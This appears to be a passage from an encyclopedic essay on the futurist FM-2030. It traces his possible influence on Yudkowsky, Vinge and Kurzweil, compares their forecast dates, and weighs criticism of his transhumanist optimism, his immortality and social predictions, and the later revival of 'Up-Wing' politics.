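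There is no evidence that any of FM-2030's ideas reached the singularitarians. The best candidate is the word "transhuman", which Yudkowsky used often, but not in FM-2030's sense of a person in transition. Yudkowsky used it for something far above human, which could be a machine. He wrote of "the gap between humans and transhumans" and of a "transhuman AI" that some people feared would exterminate humanity. Vinge had already written of "transhuman intelligence" in 1993, so Yudkowsky could have picked up this sense from him.

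Yudkowsky's own account of the singularitarians' origins also points away from FM-2030. He wrote that they had grown out of "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which had grown out of libertarian science fiction, which in turn came from science and engineering. FM-2030's politics make him an unlikely source for the libertarian part of that lineage.

Kurzweil seems closer to FM-2030 in spirit. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called himself a singularitarian, in a looser sense than Yudkowsky's, and expected people to merge with their technology. Such people would resemble FM-2030's telehumans much more than Good's machines do. But Moravec, Vinge and many science fiction writers had also described such mergers, so the resemblance alone is not enough to tell whether Kurzweil learned from FM-2030 or from one of them.

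### Three dates around 2030

A remark often attributed to FM-2030 calls the years around 2030 "a magical time", Vinge gave 2030 as his outer limit for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029. These similar dates look like better evidence of a connection, but the three men reached them in different ways.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
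| FM-2030, in 1973 | Immortality | 2003 to 2013 | His estimate of thirty or forty years |
| FM-2030, in his name | His predictions become commonplace | 2030 | His hundredth birthday |
| Vinge, in 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | The trend in computer hardware |
| Kurzweil, in 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029, then 2045 | Exponential growth in computing power per dollar |

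FM-2030 took the date 2030 from his year of birth. It does not match his own forecast in *Up-Wingers*, which put human immortality at least seventeen years earlier.

Vinge wrote in March 1993 that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by 2023. He also gave a wider range of dates, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge did not want a deadline that kept moving. He cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the hardware trend. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

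Kurzweil extended similar curves further. He distinguished the arrival of human-level AI from the singularity, which he placed in 2045, when he calculated that machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence. His dates and Vinge's are not fully independent, because both depend on the growth of computing power, so an error about that trend would have affected both.

Vinge and Kurzweil arrived at their dates independently of FM-2030's. He filed the papers for his new name in 1988, five years before Vinge's essay, and presumably took the number from the year he would turn 100.

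## How his optimism has been judged since 2000

### Bostrom's objection and the best reply to it

In the 2003 *Transhumanist FAQ*, Nick Bostrom called FM-2030's signs of a transhuman, such as androgyny and constant travel, "of dubious validity". In his 2005 history of the movement, he complained that nobody had satisfactorily explained why a person who rejects family values, "has a nose job" and spends a lot of time on planes is closer to posthumanity than anyone else.

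The objection depends on what "posthuman" means. Bostrom defined a posthuman as a being whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that it no longer clearly counts as human. If a transhuman is between human and posthuman, the signs of being transhuman should relate to greater capacities. A nose job, frequent flights and opinions about marriage do not change a person's capacities. Bostrom added that people with these traits are not necessarily more admirable than others, and that a transhuman could keep most traditional values.

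FM-2030's best reply is that the signs measure readiness for change. He told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that his book would help readers keep up with a changing world by "regularly measuring our ability to change". On this reading, cosmetic surgery shows that the patient, though no less human, does not regard the body as fixed and may therefore accept more radical alterations once doctors can offer them. Someone who has moved often and dropped inherited customs might adapt more easily too.

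More cites a 2005 pilot study in which religious attitudes correlated negatively with acceptance of transhumanist ideas. This is some evidence that the absence of religious belief, one of FM-2030's signs of a transhuman, is associated with accepting those ideas. Bostrom observed that few transhumanists are cultural conservatives. He left open whether the two outlooks conflict or whether nobody had seriously tried to combine them, and he imagined a drug that would protect the traditional family by strengthening long-term bonds between couples.

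But someone can approve of transhumanism without being ready to alter their own body. Surgery and constant flying also cost money, so they may indicate wealth more than openness. An atheist who became devout would lose marks despite having shown a considerable ability to change. FM-2030's students scored better as they retook the tests, but they may have learned which answers he preferred. A proper test would be to follow high and low scorers for years and see who took up new enhancements first, but he is not known to have tried this.

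Even if a test supported FM-2030's signs of transhumanity, it would show only that they predict who will welcome enhancement. FM-2030 made the stronger claim that transhumans were the first of a new kind of evolutionary being. Bostrom's objection in the FAQ succeeds against that claim. He argued that people cannot become posthuman by thinking differently about themselves, because becoming posthuman would require radical changes to the brain and body.

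### Progress without guarantees

Max More shared FM-2030's hopes but not his certainty. FM-2030 had called immortality inevitable, whereas More wrote that transhumanists believe in the possibility and desirability of progress, "not its inevitability". He also held that no specific prediction is essential to transhumanism, which has goals, such as abolishing ageing, but no fixed means or schedule for reaching them. He still expected technology in general to keep advancing, so a long stagnation would count against his view.

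More and Vita-More edited *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), the movement's first academic anthology. As Mar pointed out, it contains none of FM-2030's writings, although More discusses him in the introductory essay. Mar counted FM-2030 among those who had "rushed through the gate" before more rigorous thinkers arrived.

The movement also began to pay more attention to catastrophe. According to More, early transhumanists mostly argued that radical technologies were plausible, and they could consider the dangers more fully once more people accepted this. By 2003, Bostrom was warning that some of these technologies could threaten human survival, and he called preventing disasters "an essential part of the transhumanist agenda". More welcomed a clear view of the risks but thought dwelling on catastrophes could make them seem inevitable, or even desirable.

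This shift contradicts one of FM-2030's premises. His Up-Wingers accepted "no tragedy as irreversible". His optimism relied on people being able to correct their mistakes, but extinction would be irreversible because nobody would be left to undo it.

Mar calls FM-2030's attitude to technology irresponsible for a related reason. In her account, the strategist Herman Kahn described what nuclear fallout would do and the architect Buckminster Fuller argued for sustainable design, while FM-2030 promoted progress and left others to deal with its consequences. Benjamin Tiven, who wrote the Bidoun essay, suggests that "fear was the secret sharer" of this optimism, because FM-2030 expected people to be saved by robotics, cybernetics and atomic energy, the technologies that many dreaded most during the Cold War.

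### Praise for his boldness

FM-2030's admirers kept repeating praise that the futurist Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock*, had given him decades earlier. In 1973 Toffler had welcomed *Up-Wingers* as the voice of "a new, non-mystical consciousness and a new, non-petty politics". In 1989 he called FM-2030 "gutsy and truly a visionary", and said that people did not have to agree with him on everything to find him refreshing. Vita-More included a version of the 1973 praise when she told the Extropians of FM-2030's death.

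Her own tribute appears in a memoir by his friend, the writer Jack Nichols, in *FM*. She called FM-2030's way of combining ideas "a catalytic force" and said his vision still inspired "even the most complacent of minds". This was generous, given that he had opposed her manifesto, though people rarely bring up old disagreements in a tribute.

Toffler and Vita-More praised FM-2030's effect on an audience but did not vouch for his forecasts. Judged by that effect, he did what his 1973 manifesto had set out to do. Nichols supposed that his optimism was partly a strategy, because optimism wins converts who will work for a vision, while pessimism breeds only apathy. Max More, by contrast, had warned that faith in a better future makes people passive. Tributes cannot settle this disagreement because they come from people whom FM-2030 spurred into action, and anyone who took his promises as a reason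 to wait had no cause to write one.

### Endless life by 2030

For most of his career as a futurist, FM-2030 predicted that immortality was about thirty years away. In 1973 he expected it in thirty or forty years. In the 1981 article excerpted by Gizmodo, he wrote that "around 2010" life expectancy would be indefinite, disease would not exist and death would be rare and "not permanent". Shortly before he died in 2000, according to Miami New Times' *His Name Is FM-2030*, he believed that the technology to keep people alive forever would exist in thirty years.

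FM-2030's forecast for 2010 failed completely. His forecast for 2030 has two parts. The first, that the technology will exist by then, is easy to check. The second is that anyone still around in 2030 would have "a very good chance" of being around indefinitely. This does not require a cure for ageing by that year, only that medicine afterwards improves quickly enough to keep each survivor alive until the next advance. Advocates of life extension call this "longevity escape velocity", which begins when treatments add more than one year to a person's remaining life expectancy each year. The second claim could take decades to refute, because someone alive in 2030 might not die of old age until 2070.

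The evidence so far is against both claims. For much of the twentieth century, life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived countries rose by about three months per year, far short of the required rate, and the rise has slowed since about 1990. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122, still holds the record for the longest verified life. The oldest people alive in 2025 were about 116, so nobody could break her record by the end of 2026.

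Research on ageing has attracted a lot of money. Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, described investors who hope for huge returns from making death optional, but also asked whether the human body had already reached its limits. No treatment available in 2026 stops people from ageing. Even if researchers found one tomorrow, they would need many years to show that it kept people alive indefinitely, so the technology is very unlikely to arrive on FM-2030's schedule.

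### Right about the devices, wrong about the institutions

His social forecasts did better, at least on communications. In 1989, when the Los Angeles Times was still asking its readers whether they knew what electronic mail was, FM-2030 was telling people that they would become ineffective at work without such technology. For most office workers, he was right. Mar credits him with foreseeing a worldwide network that would keep everyone constantly connected, though others also predicted networks. She also says that he was among the first to write about solar energy, 3D printing and globalisation. This is too generous on solar energy, since Bell Labs had demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954.

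He was much less reliable on the nation-state, which he said in 1989 had "lost viability". In a *New York Times* opinion piece published on 4 September 1972, he called the Arab-Israeli conflict a "monumental bore" and said that the world was evolving irreversibly beyond the idea of a national homeland. The next day, Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics. One attack cannot refute a long-range forecast, but the conflict has continued for a quarter of a century since his death. National governments also closed their borders in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

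Judgments of FM-2030's optimism depend on which of his forecasts one counts. Farsight's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020), from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, concludes that very little of what he and other radical futurists of his time predicted has come true. Vice is more favorable, calling his arguments naïve at times but in some ways prophetic.

| FM-2030's forecast | Position in 2026 |
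|---|---|
| People will shop, learn and consult doctors at a distance | Common, though shops, schools and surgeries remain |
| Government will exist "mainly in name" by the 2000s, as citizens vote directly by transceiver | Wrong: elected officials still govern |
| The American presidency will become ceremonial | Wrong |
| Family will have given way to "Universal life" around 2010 | Wrong: most children still grow up with their biological parents |
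| People will live all over the solar system around 2010 | Wrong: nobody has gone to Mars |
| Parents will select sex cells, and will come to regard conventional reproduction as haphazard | Partly right: IVF and donor banks are routine, but most conception is conventional |

He was usually right about what a device would do and wrong about what would disappear as a result. People can now shop at a distance and talk to anyone on earth, but they still use shops and passports. He also expected the family to disappear. In a 1985 talk at UCLA, quoted by Nichols, he pointed to 55 million single adults in the United States, later marriages and a fertility rate of 1.8 children per woman. American fertility has since fallen to about 1.6, so he had spotted a real trend, but many people were only marrying later and having fewer children.

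### The return of "Up-Wing"

FM-2030's political vocabulary has lasted better than the dates he predicted. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One* (2014), Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, credited him with the division between up and down. Fuller predicted a "90-degree revolution" in politics. He sees the left as an uneasy alliance of technocrats and communitarians, and the right as an uneasy alliance of libertarians and traditionalists. He expected the technocrats and libertarians to join forces as Up-Wingers, and the communitarians and traditionalists to become Down-Wingers. He admitted that producing an Up-Wing manifesto would be much easier than winning an election.

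Fuller tied this division to More's "proactionary principle", under which policymakers treat risk as an opportunity and consider the harm of doing nothing, rather than avoiding serious risks as the precautionary principle requires. He told the Breakthrough Institute that where precautionary thinkers see irreversible loss, proactionaries "think in terms of compensation for damages". He was more candid than FM-2030 about the harm progress does along the way, but his version has the same weakness, because nobody can compensate an extinct species. He argued that failing to change in a changing world is itself likely to lead to extinction, which may be true but does not justify every risk.

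Academic reviewers have been sceptical. In *Book Review Symposium*, David and Meredith (2016) discussed a book by Fuller and Veronika Lipinska and wrote that up and down "allegedly" replace left and right. They objected that faith in risk-taking entrepreneurs does not disprove the value of expertise outside the market. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls FM-2030 "utopian in the extreme", arguing that if no predicament is permanent, "no context is relevant". That criticism goes too far, because someone can believe that doctors will eventually cure ageing and still care who gets a hospital bed this winter.

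James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, brought the term "Up Wing" to a wider public in *The Conservative Futurist* (2023). He defines it as a "solution-oriented future optimism", based on the idea that technology-driven economic growth can solve big problems. In a passage quoted in The Dispatch's *Standing Beside History, Yelling ‘Go!’*, he puts the burden of proof on "the defender of stasis". He wants more public research, faster building and rapid work on AI, biotechnology and space. He also defends market capitalism and wants families to be able to afford the children they want, so his version keeps little of the thought of FM-2030, who wanted to abolish marriage and private possessions.

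Pethokoukis dates the "Great Downshift", his term for a slowdown in technological progress and growth, to about 1972 or 1973. If he is right, FM-2030 announced an age of abundance in *Up-Wingers* (1973) just as growth faltered. Pethokoukis blames the slowdown partly on regulation and a culture that had grown afraid of risk. FM-2030's defenders could similarly argue that Down-Wingers delayed the future he predicted. That argument might explain the delays in nuclear power and supersonic flight, but not in immortality, because scientists did not know how to stop ageing and changing the rules would not have given them that knowledge.

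This kind of optimism had become more fashionable by 2024, at least in the technology industry. In *Tech Strikes Back*, Asparouhova (2024) defended "accelerationism", the view that technological progress should go faster, as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. In *Is a future-optimist Vibe Shift happening?*, Pethokoukis (2024) wrote more cautiously that the evidence of an Up-Wing shift seemed "more impressionistic than empirical".

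Robert Bellafiore reviewed Pethokoukis's book in the same issue of The New Atlantis that carried Asparouhova's essay. His review, *Accelerating to Where?*, names FM-2030 as the source of the terms and remarks that he is "not obviously a promising font of conservative wisdom". Bellafiore's main objection is that Up-Wing thinking leaves out politics. People want things they cannot all have together, he argues, and politics is how they fight over which to choose. Up-Wingers hope that abundance will end the fight, leaving only technical questions about means. He argues that new technologies cause new fights, over surveillance, artificial wombs or whether people should extend their lives at all, and that faster progress cannot settle where a society ought to go.

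The objection applies to FM-2030 even more than to Pethokoukis. The constant electronic voting he proposed would decide who wins, but it would not reconcile the losers to the result. He made this mistake in his 1972 article when he treated two peoples' claims to the same land as a failure to keep up with the times.

Bellafiore also criticises the contempt for the past that Pethokoukis shares with FM-2030, who insisted that "no civilization of the past was great". The builders of medieval cathedrals started work they would never see finished and relied on their descendants to value it. Bellafiore asks why anyone would attempt such projects if the next generation will scoff at them and start again. FM-2030 had an answer, since he expected to be alive to see the work completed, but it depends on his forecast of immortality being right.

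### Torres and Hughes on inevitable progress

The philosopher Émile Torres attacks transhumanism as a movement, particularly its supporters in Silicon Valley, but some of the criticism also applies to FM-2030. The last word in the title of Torres (2026), *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and several related movements. Torres recalls being horrified by Kurzweil's estimate that a planet like ours has only a "better than even chance" of surviving its advanced technology. Kurzweil's next book persuaded Torres that nothing could stop this technology, and Torres came to embrace the singularity and later worked as Kurzweil's research assistant. Torres now rejects the belief in inevitability, which FM-2030 also held about immortality.

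Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that copying a mind into a computer would not preserve the person. If a technician made two copies and deleted one, the person would be both alive and dead. Since that is impossible, neither copy can be the person. FM-2030 expected people to download their minds to computers, and if Torres is right, this would not have kept them alive. The argument does not apply to FM-2030's other proposal, moving a living brain into a new body, because nothing is copied.

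James Hughes, a sociologist who has argued for a "democratic transhumanism" since 2004, tries to keep the optimism without assuming that progress is inevitable. *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (Hughes, 2026) also discusses a movement and its rivals rather than FM-2030. In it, Hughes calls himself and his allies "unapologetically techno-optimistic about human potential" and looks forward to a world without scarcity. But he calls it a "dangerous lie" that profit-driven progress corrects itself or automatically benefits everyone. He also thinks that the left lets billionaires monopolise hope when it rejects technology.

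FM-2030 had expected abundance to spread without much redistribution and government to fade away. Hughes expects innovation to concentrate wealth and power unless democratic governments regulate it and share the benefits as public goods. The price of cryonics gives Hughes's view some support. According to Farsight, Alcor, which stores FM-2030's remains, charged about $80,000 in 2020 to preserve a head and $220,000 for a whole body. FM-2030 would probably have replied that everyone would reach immortality eventually, but that would not help people who die before they can afford it.
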